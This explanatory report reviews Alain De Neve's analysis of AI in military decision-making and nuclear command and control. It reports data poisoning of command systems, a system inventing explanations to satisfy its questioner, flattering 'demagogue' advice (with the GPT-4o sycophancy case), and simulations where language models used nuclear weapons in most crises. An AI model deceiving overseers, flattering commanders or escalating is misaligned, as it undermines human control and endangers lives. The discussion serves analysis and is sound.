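# Alain De Neve on artificial intelligence in military operations and decision-making

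## Who is Alain De Neve, and what does he expect AI to do for armed forces?

Alain De Neve is a political scientist at the Institut royal supérieur de défense (IRSD), the Belgian defence ministry's institute for research and higher education. He works in its Centre for Security and Defence Studies, where he studies how new technology affects armed forces and the companies that equip them. According to his IRSD profile, *Alain De Neve*, he took a degree of advanced studies in political science at the Catholic University of Louvain and specialises in defence innovation, the arms industry and aerospace. His listed areas of expertise also include AI, weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, energy security, drones and the militarisation of space. He therefore approaches AI as a student of strategy and weapons programmes, not as an engineer. Between February 2015 and November 2025, he wrote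 or co-wrote eighteen of the IRSD's *e-Notes*, a series of papers on current affairs. Most of his are about space, missiles and nuclear forces, and none has AI in its title. The closest is "Edge of Tomorrow" (January 2024), on the ethics and strategy of emerging technologies in war.

De Neve makes most of his arguments about military AI in two French texts. *Les organisations de défense face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle* (De Neve, March 2021) examines how AI affects strategy and military action, in six chapters that run from the origins of the discipline to the law of war. He says that the study argues neither for nor against AI, and that the views are his own, not necessarily those of the institute or the Belgian government. He wrote it before chatbots built on large language models became common, so the systems he has in mind mostly recognise, classify and predict.

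The 2021 study gives the general account of what armies can do with AI. In June 2025, in *Guerre, paix et algorithmes*, De Neve (2025) turned to the narrower subject of nuclear command and control. Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders direct forces. He asks under what conditions AI could take an operational role in the chain that leads to a nuclear decision, and how this would affect relations between states.

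### What he means by AI

De Neve uses "AI" only for a scientific discipline. It began at Dartmouth College in 1956, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon hoped to understand intelligence by reproducing its mechanisms on a machine. He prefers to call the devices and programs that came out of the discipline "AI systems", and he divides such a system into three parts. Sensors collect data from the surroundings, processors interpret the data and choose a course of action, and a feedback loop lets the system adjust to the changes its action has caused. Asking what a product senses, computes and alters removes most of its mystique. De Neve cites Patrick Bezombes, deputy director of the French forces' joint centre for concepts and doctrine, who thinks the public excitement about AI would probably never have arisen if engineers had kept older names such as "signal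 processing" and "automation".

He also separates AI from autonomous weapons. Drones, autonomous weapons and AI are linked, but a drone can fly by remote control with little or no AI, and an AI system may do nothing but sort maintenance records. De Neve considers the common assumption that AI's natural military role is to give weapons the power to decide a fantasy in many respects, or at least a misreading of what the technology can do. His notion of autonomy is strict. Again drawing on Bezombes, he defines an autonomous being as one that can step outside the rules it has received. By that standard, no existing machine is autonomous, and no army would want one that was.

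De Neve sets aside science fiction and the prophecies of Ray Kurzweil, the American futurist who expects humans and machines to merge. His own description of AI is modest. An AI application is a mathematical model, trained on digital data that its makers take to represent the environment where it will later work. Most of the limits he sets for AI follow from this description.

One of his supporting arguments now looks weaker. He holds that each type of problem needs its own algorithm, because of a theorem that no algorithm beats all others if every possible problem is equally likely. The theorem is sound, but the problems people actually give machines are not a random draw from all possible problems, and they share structure that one model can exploit. So the theorem gives little reason to expect military AI to remain a collection of single-purpose tools.

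### More general than foot soldier

De Neve's central claim is that he expects AI to contribute less on the battlefield than in helping people make decisions, and perhaps in making them itself. He says AI will look more like a general than a foot soldier, a comparison he calls somewhat crude. In decision support, software analyses, predicts or recommends while a person decides. De Neve also raises the possibility of the machine deciding, but does not endorse it.

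De Neve expects headquarters to gain more from AI than troops at the front, mainly because of the volume of data. Satellites, drones, ground stations, ships, intercepted traffic and open sources now produce more than people can read, and the human capacity to process it has not grown. He borrows a formula from Thibodeaux and colleagues (2006), IS = IM + ISR + IO, in which information superiority is the sum of information management, intelligence-gathering capabilities (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) and information operations. Nobody can put numbers into the formula, and taken literally it is misleading, since in a sum more collection always helps, whereas De Neve argues that a flood of unsorted data slows a commander down. Still, it reflects his view that armies have plenty of sensors but lack the means to turn the data into something a person can act on in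 time.

The strengths he lists for AI fit that shortage. AI systems can work on complex problems whose outcome is uncertain, detect and process more information, and faster, than any human can, and find correlations between fields that nobody had connected. These tasks resemble staff work. SAGE, which the United States built from 1950 to watch for a Soviet nuclear attack and organise the response, is a precedent from the very start of the field. De Neve describes it as the first non-human device to analyse information and steer decisions in near real time.

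His remaining reason is that armed forces cannot tolerate equipment that may disobey orders, so a truly autonomous weapon has no military use. This is the weakest part of his argument, because it applies only to weapons that might disobey. It gives armies no reason to refuse a machine that finds and attacks targets within the limits its commander has set.

He is more cautious about the "general" than the image suggests. He asks whether soldiers will accept an order from a synthetic intelligence as legitimate or question it more readily than a human officer's, and whether politicians will hand part of an operation to a system that only a small circle of experts understands. He leaves both questions open. Four years later, in an article on nuclear weapons, De Neve wrote that the issue is less whether AI can take the human's place than how far it can assist without upsetting strategic stability.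 That sounds like a retreat from the 2021 wording, which had left room for the machine to decide. But it may only reflect the subject, since states have always been most reluctant to give up control over nuclear weapons.

### The uses he foresees

The second chapter of the 2021 study runs through nine uses, and the evidence behind them is very uneven.

De Neve lists understanding and anticipation first, and they make most sense together with data processing, which he lists as a separate use. AI would take in everything that sensors and intelligence services collect, including radar and infrared readings, satellite images, reports from human sources, diplomatic and open-source material, and even online rumours and disinformation campaigns. It should produce a filtered picture of the situation and early notice of "weak signals", the faint signs of a coming move that intelligence services used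 to miss. De Neve expects the intelligence staffs and commanders who act on this information to understand a crisis faster, have more time to compare options and suffer fewer surprises.

De Neve's expectation that AI will help armed forces process data and anticipate events is reasonable, but he gives few cases to support it. The best evidence is in a different chapter. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri published work in which they trained a deep-learning model on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. (Deep learning uses layered networks of simple computing units that adjust themselves to examples.) The model identified Chinese missile sites with about 90 per cent accuracy in 42 minutes, a job that would have taken a human analyst more than 60 hours. It had trouble with camouflaged positions, which is a serious weakness because an enemy would use camouflage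 to defeat it. The experiment supports the claim about data processing but gives little support to the one about anticipation, since finding a launcher in a photograph is much easier than predicting what its crew will do next week.

For planning, an AI system uses data on the people and equipment available, the terrain and the positions of forces. It models how an operation might unfold under many combinations of these and gives planners a range of tested options. Once the operation has begun, it keeps reassessing the plan as new data arrive. The system does the analysis and commanders make the choices, a division of work called human-machine teaming.

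People can have less to do in the conduct of operations. De Neve's example is Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against short-range missiles and artillery shells. It detects a projectile at launch, calculates its trajectory, works out whether it threatens a town or a military force, and uses that to determine whether to shoot it down. He classes its deployment as "automated (and not autonomous)" but slips a few lines later, writing that it takes this decision autonomously and almost instantly. Iron Dome is automated by his strict definition because it never departs from its rules, but it is also autonomous in the ordinary sense because it picks its targets by itself. It does this at the front, not in a headquarters.

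Drones are the use that fits the thesis least well. De Neve sees two ways to coordinate a swarm: a distant AI system could steer the drones through satellite relays, or a "mother" craft inside the swarm could carry the AI system and pilot the rest. The drones could saturate enemy air defences, or gather intelligence together over a wide or contaminated area. He points to an American demonstration in October 2016, when three fighter aircraft released 103 Perdix mini-drones, and to British work on a swarming squadron meant to overwhelm defences. The American trial showed that a hundred small drones could be released and coordinated, but not how they would fare against jamming or enemy fire.

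To protect soldiers, sensors on the body would send health data to a system that warns of danger in real time. AI would also make training simulators more lifelike, and robots could take over mine clearance and movement through contaminated ground. Equipment and displays would adapt to each soldier's habits, which De Neve calls personalisation, and troops abroad would have instant translation. He adds, as a more disputed idea, that AI might help troops tell fighters from civilians. He cites no results for any of these uses.

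The chapter also describes shared learning, in which a system that has improved its behaviour through experience can pass the improvement at once to every other system built on the same logic. Recruits cannot pass on what they learn this way, and De Neve expects shared learning to save a lot of time and money. A mistake would spread just as quickly, which is one reason he worries about learning that no human checks.

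De Neve's most concrete figures are for predictive maintenance, which uses an aircraft's repair records to forecast which parts will need attention before they fail. Mechanics and logistics officers then act on the forecasts. In late 2017, the Californian company C3.ai began a prototype for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit on the E-3 Sentry radar aircraft, and later extended it to the C-5 Galaxy transport and the F-35 fighter. By the end of the trial in December 2019, the prototype could forecast about a third of the unscheduled maintenance events in the subsystems it covered. In its annual report for 2018, the unit estimated that applying the method to all the Pentagon's aircraft could save 3 to 5 billion dollars a year.

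Predicting a third of breakdowns is useful, but the other two thirds still came as a surprise. De Neve gives no rate of false alarms, so nobody can tell how many sound parts the mechanics would replace for nothing. The savings are an extrapolation by the office that sponsored the trial. Even so, this use of AI, which helps mechanics rather than generals or foot soldiers, is the best supported of those he lists.

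De Neve gives cyber defence the most space and thinks the strengths of AI will show best there. The systems read traces of network activity, group them, classify attacks and pick out faint anomalies, and security teams respond. But he says most of the AI systems that defended networks when he wrote relied on algorithms from the 1980s. They could not reconstruct the chain of actions that had caused the damage, or detect advanced persistent threats, which are long, well-funded intrusions of the kind that states run (the first known case, Titan Rain, lasted three years). He attributes these weaknesses mainly to secrecy. Victims keep the details of real attacks confidential, so the defending systems cannot learn from them and always lag behind.

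De Neve's own verdict on the chapter is that AI does not seem to create new military applications but multiplies the effect of existing ones. Yet in the summary of the same study he writes that AI will affect how decision-makers perceive their strategic environment as never before. The two statements are compatible if the novelty lies in AI's effect on decision-makers rather than in the equipment. This is the point of the image of the general, but a catalogue of equipment cannot show that it is true.

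### What could hold it back

The first limit De Neve names is that training data must be renewed whenever the world changes, because a model is only as good as the match between the two. This is hard in war, since an air force has very little data on how its aircraft behave in combat, whereas an airline has years of records on its aircraft in service. Armies also divide the data they do have by level of classification, by service, and by country within a coalition. The commercial boom in AI relied on huge, open, constantly refreshed stores of data, and conditions in a defence ministry are nearly the opposite. AI systems on board vehicles and aircraft also consume energy that may be scarce. De Neve adds weaknesses in the technology itself, including opaque reasoning and the risk that an enemy corrupts the training data.

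De Neve gives most weight to organisations. People in the defence industry have told him that technical performance depends largely on money, and he sees the main uncertainties as human. An army that wants to use AI well must change how it collects, stores and shares data, whom it recruits and what skills it rewards, and these changes disturb its hierarchies and relations of influence. In support, he cites a 1999 RAND study of past revolutions in military affairs, in which Richard Hundley found that dominant powers rarely led them and that success required suitable organisations and doctrine as well as new devices. De Neve infers that the inventors of military AI may not be the ones who benefit from it, and that an army that buys the systems without reforming itself may get little for its money. He also fears that staff will come to rely so heavily on convenient tools that they lose the skill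 to notice when the tools go wrong.

De Neve thinks AI may be a speculative bubble, because investors expect too much and many start-ups use the label only to attract them. Past "AI winters", when funders lost patience and research stalled, show that a crash can happen. He does not conclude that the technology is worthless. Drawing on the French essayist Laurent Alexandre and on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, he argues that a crash would clear out the weak firms and might even be a condition of further progress. That is plausible for an economy as a whole, but less reassuring for a defence ministry whose supplier is one of the weak firms, a case he does not discuss.

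### France five years later

The French forces offer a fair test of these expectations, because their projects match several entries in the catalogue. In September 2026 they showed the press Arcadia, a future command system that uses AI. Lausson (2026) explains in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* that Arcadia is the French answer to Maven, the system of the American company Palantir, and will not enter service before the end of 2027. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) links Arcadia to a kind of war in which forces must process millions of pieces of data a minute, which matches De Neve's argument about volume. It also quotes the chief of the defence staff on the need to master those data without depending on China or the United States. Euronews' *Manœuvres de l'OTAN* (2026) reported that France was already trying out a combat AI in NATO exercises in June,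 also as an alternative to the American system.

AI for anticipating an enemy's actions has also advanced. The French army has tested a system that predicts enemy movements, according to Boero (2026) in *Je vois tout*. The test took place in an exercise, which is still quite different from a war against an opponent who knows that his movements are being predicted.

Arcadia is one of several projects at Amiad, the French defence ministry's AI agency. Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, also describes a robotic unit called Pendragon and a partnership with the French company Mistral, whose AI is used to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and pilot Pendragon. In 2021 De Neve expected a separate algorithm for each type of problem, whereas here a single supplier of generative AI covers all three tasks. These uses also fall at different points in his image, since contracts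 and naval plans are staff work, while a robotic unit is much closer to the foot soldier.

Events in Ukraine are a stronger challenge to that half of the thesis. On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had, for the first time in history, taken an enemy position using only robots and drones (de Roucy Rochegonde, 2026). De Neve could reply, drawing on his own distinctions, that people can steer such machines from a distance, so an assault by machines is not necessarily an assault by AI. The strength of that reply depends on how much the machines steered themselves, which Zelensky's announcement does not establish. Even then, the reply supports De Neve's definition of AI more than his forecast. A reader of his 2021 study would have expected AI to change headquarters before the front line, but when machines reportedly took the position, the French command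 system was still more than a year from service.

The delay fits his warning that organisations absorb new technology slowly, though we cannot tell from one programme whether the cause is organisation, engineering or budget. Adoption has been faster at lower levels. The French 152nd Infantry Regiment got its first drone in 2019. By 2026, Boero reports, it was building its own and had set up a dedicated drone section, which it tested at the Mourmelon camp at the end of June.

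## How could AI lead commanders to bad decisions?

An AI system in a headquarters is supposed to process more information than any staff could and warn commanders earlier. In his 2025 article, De Neve describes four ways this can go wrong. A model can fit past data too closely (overfitting), flag ordinary fluctuations as crises (over-objectification), take in data that an enemy has tampered with (data poisoning), or produce conclusions that nobody can trace (the black box). All four can occur in a system that only advises, where the damage depends on what people do with the advice. De Neve discusses that mostly in the 2021 study.

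### Two ways to mistake noise for signal

A model overfits when it is flexible enough to match everything in its historical training examples, including coincidences that will never recur. It then does very well on old cases and badly on new ones. De Neve considers a system that follows many political and military indicators in real time after learning from a large but fixed body of data. Such a system may miss a new kind of signal, and so detect a break from past patterns late or misjudge where a situation is heading. Engineers usually check for overfitting by holding back part of the data and testing the model on it. That helps less in crisis warning, because there are few past crises to hold back and the most dangerous one may have no precedent.

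De Neve uses the term over-objectification (*sur-objectivation*) for when a model classifies normal fluctuations or ambiguous signals as the start of a crisis. The signals may come from satellite images, human sources or computer networks. A diplomat might have judged the same disturbances temporary, or expected existing institutions to absorb them.

De Neve presents over-objectification as the opposite of overfitting. This fairly describes the symptoms, since one model misses a real crisis and the other detects one that isn't there, but the causes need not be opposite. In machine learning, the opposite of overfitting is underfitting, where a model is too simple to capture the real pattern. An overfitted model can easily raise false alarms too. Suppose tanker aircraft happened to change base shortly before two crises in the training data. A model that learned this coincidence would raise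 an alarm at the next routine move, and might miss a crisis in which the tankers stayed where they were. Making the model less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but its predictions would still depend on the coincidence.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

This problem is worse than De Neve suggests because real crises are rare. He gives no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that a model assesses the situation once per period and that one period in 1,000 precedes a real crisis. The model detects 99 per cent of those periods (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others.

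Of 100,000 periods, 100 precede a crisis, and the model flags 99 of them. The other 99,900 are quiet, but a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces 999 false alarms. The commander therefore receives 1,098 alerts, of which 99, or about 9 per cent, are right. If over-objectification raised the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, only about 2 per cent of the alerts would be right.

An alert that is right 9 per cent of the time is still useful, because it raises the estimated chance of a crisis ninetyfold. Commanders go wrong when they think "99 per cent" is the chance that this particular alert is true, or when they stop reading alerts after the tenth false one. If a second system with the same error rates and independent errors must agree before anyone sounds the alarm, about 91 per cent of the joint alerts are right, though the pair misses about two crises in 100 instead of one. Cold War officers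 applied the same principle when they checked warnings against radar. But two models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds little.

How sensitive a government makes its alarm depends partly on which error it fears most. In the 2021 study, De Neve discusses Lora Saalman's argument that American forces mainly fear a false positive, an alarm without an attack, while Chinese planners mainly fear a false negative, an attack that nobody detects. If she is right, the two countries could tune identical software differently, and the Chinese version would raise more false alarms.

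### When an enemy supplies the data

De Neve also asks what would happen if an adversary exploited over-objectification. An enemy could feed a working system false content, such as doctored videos or invented statements. It could also tamper with the training data beforehand, which is called data poisoning. Poisoned examples change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how much each input counts, so the distortion lasts. A commander who spots a forged video can discard it, but may have no reason to suspect a poisoned model, which can behave normally on almost everything. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, warns that neither the operator nor the AI might recognise the change. This warning is in tension with De Neve's hopes for anticipation, since in 2021 he wanted AI to take in open sources and even online rumours, which anyone can write.

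As evidence, De Neve says that senior military and civilian officials from NATO countries took part in several wargames in which false content misled an AI command system. He adds that in some cases the training data had already been corrupted. His only reference is a 2019 article in the journal *Survival* by Mark Fitzpatrick, whose first name he wrongly gives as Matthew. Johnson cites the same article as the source for a single workshop at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, and says it showed what manipulated inputs "might" do to early-warning systems. Johnson mentions neither NATO officials nor a working AI system. His description sounds more like a scenario in which the organisers stipulated that the AI had been deceived. If so, it could show how people cope with a deceived system, but not how easily an enemy could deceive a real one.

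Such wargames have since used real AI. In the one behind the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés faced an AI-powered adversary in an Arctic scenario. The organisers gave all players, including the AI, incomplete information and recorded what each side produced. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia then judged whether the AI had behaved as Russia plausibly would. This tested whether a model can play a convincing enemy, not whether forged content can mislead a command system. Computer scientists have demonstrated in many experiments that AI is vulnerable to data poisoning, but De Neve's wargames are poor evidence for how it would work in a headquarters.

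### The black box

Poisoning is hard to catch partly because users can't easily see how a deep neural network reached its conclusion. De Neve calls the correlations these networks find "asemantic" because, however accurate, they usually mean nothing to a person. It may therefore be impossible to reconstruct a chain of cause and effect that would justify a recommendation. An officer can ask a human analyst why she expects an attack and judge her reasons, but can judge a black box only by its past record, which may be of little use in a new kind of crisis.

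De Neve is more hopeful about partial explanations in the 2021 study. He describes XAI, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that aimed to turn the black box into a "glass box". An expert should be able to learn why the system chose an option, tell whether the decision succeeded, judge how far to trust the system and correct its training. The expert would not need to understand the system completely. De Neve says a bank's AI may weigh hundreds of variables before it grants a loan, but three or four probably account for the decision, and a person can check those.

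De Neve doubts this will work for future networks. Even if such a system could lay out its whole process, he expects the result to mean nothing to a human reader, because he sees an "irreducible fracture" between the machine's abilities and the brain's. He also warns that a system could make up an explanation just to satisfy the person asking. One could ask the same question twice and look for inconsistencies, but he concedes that this is almost impossible in practice when a system handles thousands of variables. The test would not prove much anyway, since a false explanation can be consistent.

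In both texts, De Neve maintains that the best-performing models are also the least interpretable, relying in 2021 on a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She found that when the data are tables of meaningful quantities, a simple model that people can read often predicts as well as a complex one. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and criminal record could predict reoffending as accurately as a commercial tool that American courts use.

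Whether the claim holds depends on the task. It holds quite well for images and language, where no interpretable model performs as well as deep networks, so it applies to finding missile sites in satellite photographs. It is much weaker for maintenance records. Simple models may also suit crisis warning, at least when the inputs are a table of indicators, because there are only a few dozen past crises to learn from and a complex model can easily overfit them.

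De Neve goes further in 2025 and says that the best systems escape any truly informed human control. Research on the inner workings of neural networks only partly supports this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a language model reached its answers, and could change an answer by altering an intermediate step. People can therefore learn something about why a model behaves as it does, but the researchers' method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

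### More data and less time

Commanders have a strong reason to accept these risks because they have more to read and less time to read it. According to De Neve, an American president once had about 30 minutes to respond to intercontinental missiles and 15 to respond to submarine-launched ones, but some newer weapons leave about five. Faster processing of sensor data could give decision-makers more time, though nothing guarantees that they will get the minutes saved. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also sees a benefit in using AI for early warning, provided that governments understand the risks better. But SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that errors and miscalculation may increase if AI pushes decision-makers to react faster.

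Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that parts of nuclear command systems already use AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. De Neve discusses a more ambitious 2019 proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin for an AI that would detect an attack, decide and direct American nuclear forces through predetermined responses. He shares the doubts of the American scholar Michael Klare. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, against Japan in 1945, so such a system would have to learn from simulations and wargames and would inherit their assumptions.

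AI can lead commanders to bad decisions even when they keep the final say. In the Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, Klare argues that people may keep the authority to launch while machines largely assess the enemy's intentions and narrow down the possible responses. A leader would then choose only from the options that remain.

### Obeying the machine, or refusing it

De Neve describes the chain of command as a machine that detects, a person who evaluates and decides, and a machine that carries out the decision. Many experts would allow AI into detection as long as the two automated parts are never directly connected. De Neve replies that the person between them can start to act automatically too. He cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which many volunteers obeyed an experimenter who told them to give another person what they believed were painful electric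 shocks. An operator who sees the AI as a legitimate authority might feel equally unable to disobey it.

The authority in Milgram's experiments was a person, so the comparison is only suggestive. Research on automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is more relevant. Johnson reports that people are slow to trust algorithms but trust them more as they prove reliable, even when there is evidence that the machine is wrong. Having a human in the loop does not seem to solve this problem. People who share a task with a machine tend to put in less effort, much as they do when working in a group. US Army investigators found that automation bias contributed to incidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft.

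In the exercise behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), however, players trusted advice from people more than advice from AI. But players in an exercise have little time to get used to a system, and Johnson argues that trust grows with use. He also mentions a finding that people who had been taught about automation bias made fewer errors of certain kinds.

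De Neve leaves open whether soldiers would accept a machine's order. The question is partly a legal one, because obeying an order can be a crime. Since the Nuremberg trials, soldiers have had a duty to refuse manifestly illegal orders, and De Neve argues that nobody can do this without understanding the criteria behind the order. In combat there will be no time for a clear and truthful explanation. He expects the difficulty to become acute when one AI system has programmed another, because it will be harder to trace an error to a human author. He fears that states will respond by granting soldiers a general immunity for whatever they do on a machine's instructions.

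That last step is not inevitable. Even if no person wrote the code, people still decided to put the system into service and set the rules for its use. The law could hold them responsible, which would give them a reason to demand better explanations.

### Advice that pleases, and superintelligence

A commander may also trust a system because it tells him what he wants to hear. De Neve takes this idea from the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron and the computer scientist Frédéric Alexandre, who argue that a machine has only the value people give it, and that people give it more value when they don't understand it well. Even simple robots can have this effect. Julie Carpenter interviewed American soldiers who used robots for bomb disposal. They denied any real attachment to the robots but admitted feeling sad, frustrated or angry when they lost one. A system that has learned its users' expectations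 in detail could become what De Neve calls a "demagogue", giving advice that pleases a commander instead of advice based on the battlefield.

De Neve admits that the risk is hard to picture, but a 2025 case makes it easier. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering, and explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. De Neve had described something close to this four years earlier, in one of the study's best predictions. The cause also suggests a remedy, because a defence ministry can have its systems trained on whether their forecasts come true rather than on whether officers like them. In peacetime, though, there may be few events to score the forecasts against.

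De Neve is much more dismissive of superintelligence, the idea of a machine far more capable than any human. He reviews warnings from the computer entrepreneur Bill Joy in 2000 and the physicist Stephen Hawking in 2014, along with the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman machines within thirty years. He finds such warnings unoriginal, coloured by science fiction and almost exclusively Western, and thinks they are useful mainly as a sign of a society's mood. He prefers to ask, as Tisseron and Alexandre do, who gives the machines their goals, values and limits.

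But a warning's origin is weak evidence of whether it is true. Asking who sets the goals doesn't answer the warning either, because the worry is that a very capable system might not pursue the goals its makers intended. De Neve also assumes something like superintelligence himself when he discusses the black box, since he expects networks whose abilities will seem infinite to limited human minds. People who could not check such a system's advice would already have lost much of their control over it. The question is more practical than he allowed in 2021, now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

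### A person in the process

De Neve (2025) proposes a hybrid decision process that combines the machine's computing power with human analytical judgement. This is sensible, but he does not specify how long the person should have to decide, what information they should see besides the machine's output, or what happens when their judgement differs from it. These details matter because a person who sees only the machine's output and has a few seconds to approve it adds very little judgement. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, thinks military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

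American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven system in their strikes during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir disputes that its software was at fault.

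If the press account is right, old information and misplaced trust were enough to cause the disaster, without overfitting, poisoned data or an unreadable model. De Neve had warned about both causes in 2021. If a person approved the strike, as his hybrid process would require, that step did not prevent it. But the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or what information anyone who approved the strike had.

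## Could AI make war, including nuclear war, more likely?

The third chapter of De Neve's 2021 study describes four ways AI could lead to war: an attack to stop a rival from building a powerful AI, war at machine speed (hyperwar), a chain reaction between automated systems (flash war), and the weakening of nuclear deterrence. He considers an attack on a rival's AI unlikely, describes hyperwar and flash war largely in other people's words, and worries most about the weakening of deterrence.

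### Attacking first to stop a rival's AI

This scenario concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could analyse and decide in any field. A state close to building an AGI would alarm its rivals, because it might soon be able to work out how to disable their power grids and communications in a single cyberattack and to stop anyone else from building one. The rivals might therefore attack while they still could. De Neve calls such an attack "preemptive", but strategists usually call it preventive war and use "preemptive" for a strike on an enemy who is about to attack.

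De Neve doubts that fear of a rival's AGI would lead a state to attack. He expects an AGI to give no sign of its existence, so no government would know when to strike. He adds that fear of a rival's weapons has rarely led to preventive war. But an AGI's secrecy would also make it hard for states to agree on limits, because they could not detect what they were trying to limit.

Secrecy may protect less than De Neve thinks. He concedes that states have launched such wars without material evidence of the weapons they feared, and a government that cannot check a rumour may act on it. An AGI project may also be visible, because training the largest models takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid to dominate AI, first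 with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres. They hope this threat would restrain everyone, but it could also start the war that De Neve considers improbable.

### War at machine speed

John Allen, a retired American general, and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain described hyperwar in a 2017 article. A military force repeatedly observes, interprets, decides and acts. Networks of sensors and fast processors shorten this cycle until people are the slowest part of it. The side that leaves the most decisions to machines gains the advantage, and its opponents have to follow. The volume of data is another reason to hand work to machines. De Neve says the US Air Force needed about twenty analysts working around the clock to exploit barely 10 per cent of what its sensors collected.

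Hyperwar is mainly a theory of how states would fight, but it also bears on whether they would start fighting, because it leaves them less time to back down. In *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) points out that Kennedy and Khrushchev had several days to write to each other and hesitate during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Two powers with equally advanced AI might have only minutes or seconds, and a government that stopped to consult a person would put itself at a disadvantage. She acknowledges that no such war has yet taken place, since Russia lags behind Ukraine and its backers in AI, and Iran could not respond in kind. De Neve does not estimate how likely hyperwar is, though he notes that current AI supports human decisions and that armies resist abrupt change.

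A flash war is the extreme case, in which automated systems escalate faster than anyone can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points in about 36 minutes. A fund company's unusually large sale of futures contracts used up the available buyers, and trading programs then sold aggressively and drove the price down further. In a flash war, each side's systems would react to the other's in the same way. Troop movements normally take time, which lets both sides read each other's intentions, but cyberattacks don't give them that time.

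De Neve expects a flash war to involve only computer systems, because there would be no time to use physical weapons. It could still lead to nuclear war, for example if it blinded a country's early-warning system and the government took this as the prelude to a strike.

The comparison with markets also leaves out how the crash ended. The Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, buyers came back, and prices began to recover. No similar authority can pause the systems of two hostile states at once. Each state could build delays into its own systems, but would fear being the only one to wait.

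### How AI could weaken deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. De Neve argues that AI could threaten this ability by finding mobile missile launchers in satellite and drone data, or submarines in ocean data. It could also improve missile defences, so that fewer of the surviving missiles would get through. A state with these advantages might be tempted to strike first. Its rival, fearing this, might raise its alert level or attack before it lost its weapons. This could happen even if only one of the two states had the AI. De Neve gives the example of China, which relies on mobility and camouflage to protect its arsenal from the larger one of the United States.

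De Neve's estimate of the danger varies within a few pages. He says that AI will bring no breakthrough in the foreseeable future that challenges the fundamentals of strategy, but allows for deep changes in the medium to long term. He then writes that AI will undoubtedly upset the strategic balance by exposing submarines. To show that the Pentagon already has the necessary skills, he cites the University of Missouri experiment, but it did not involve tracking moving launchers. No program can find a submarine if the sensors picked up no trace of it.

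De Neve draws on a RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), which reports on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The participants, mostly specialists in nuclear security or AI, discussed what AI might do by 2040, using scenarios such as a Russian lead in nuclear arms or the collapse of North Korea. The study's findings are therefore informed opinion and do not measure the probability of nuclear war.

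The participants broadly agreed that AI could upset nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed about how. Some thought the data were too poor and the problems too complex for AI to make much difference. Others feared that even a mediocre tracking system would frighten a rival into striking first or building more weapons. Specialists in fooling AI added that the rival could learn to deceive the system and might then regain its confidence. But an attacker that thought it could deceive the other side's warning system might become bolder.

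Geist and Lohn also use an earlier RAND model that shows how hard a disarming strike would be. Even if an attacker knows a launcher's exact position, the launcher can move while the weapon is in flight. An attacker ten minutes away would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to cover a single launcher. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would need only one or two, and at a distance of a few minutes even conventional weapons might be enough. The danger therefore comes from AI combined with weapons near the border, and states could agree to keep such weapons away. De Neve leaves this out of his discussion of disarming strikes, but it matters for a proposal he reports from Lowther and McGiffin, who advocate an American "dead hand". They suggest, as one alternative to automation, placing weapons close to an adversary so that it also has little time and agrees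 to negotiate. On RAND's analysis, that could convince the adversary that it must use its missiles or lose them.

In 2025 De Neve presented the RAND study as an examination of whether AI in command systems could trigger a war by accident, which was one of its two main cases. The participants thought an AI adviser could reduce human error if it worked well, but that people might trust it before it was reliable enough. They expected the risk to be greatest just after AI gained a new ability, when nobody yet knew its limits.

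Kenneth Payne of King's College London has since put three leading language models through 21 simulated nuclear crises, de Roucy-Rochegonde reports. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of them, and the models tried to de-escalate after an opponent's strike only 18 per cent of the time. These results are a good reason not to take nuclear advice from those models. They are weaker evidence about real crises, because the models faced no consequences and the figures include no comparison with human players under the same rules.

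### Perimetr, ERCS and SAPE

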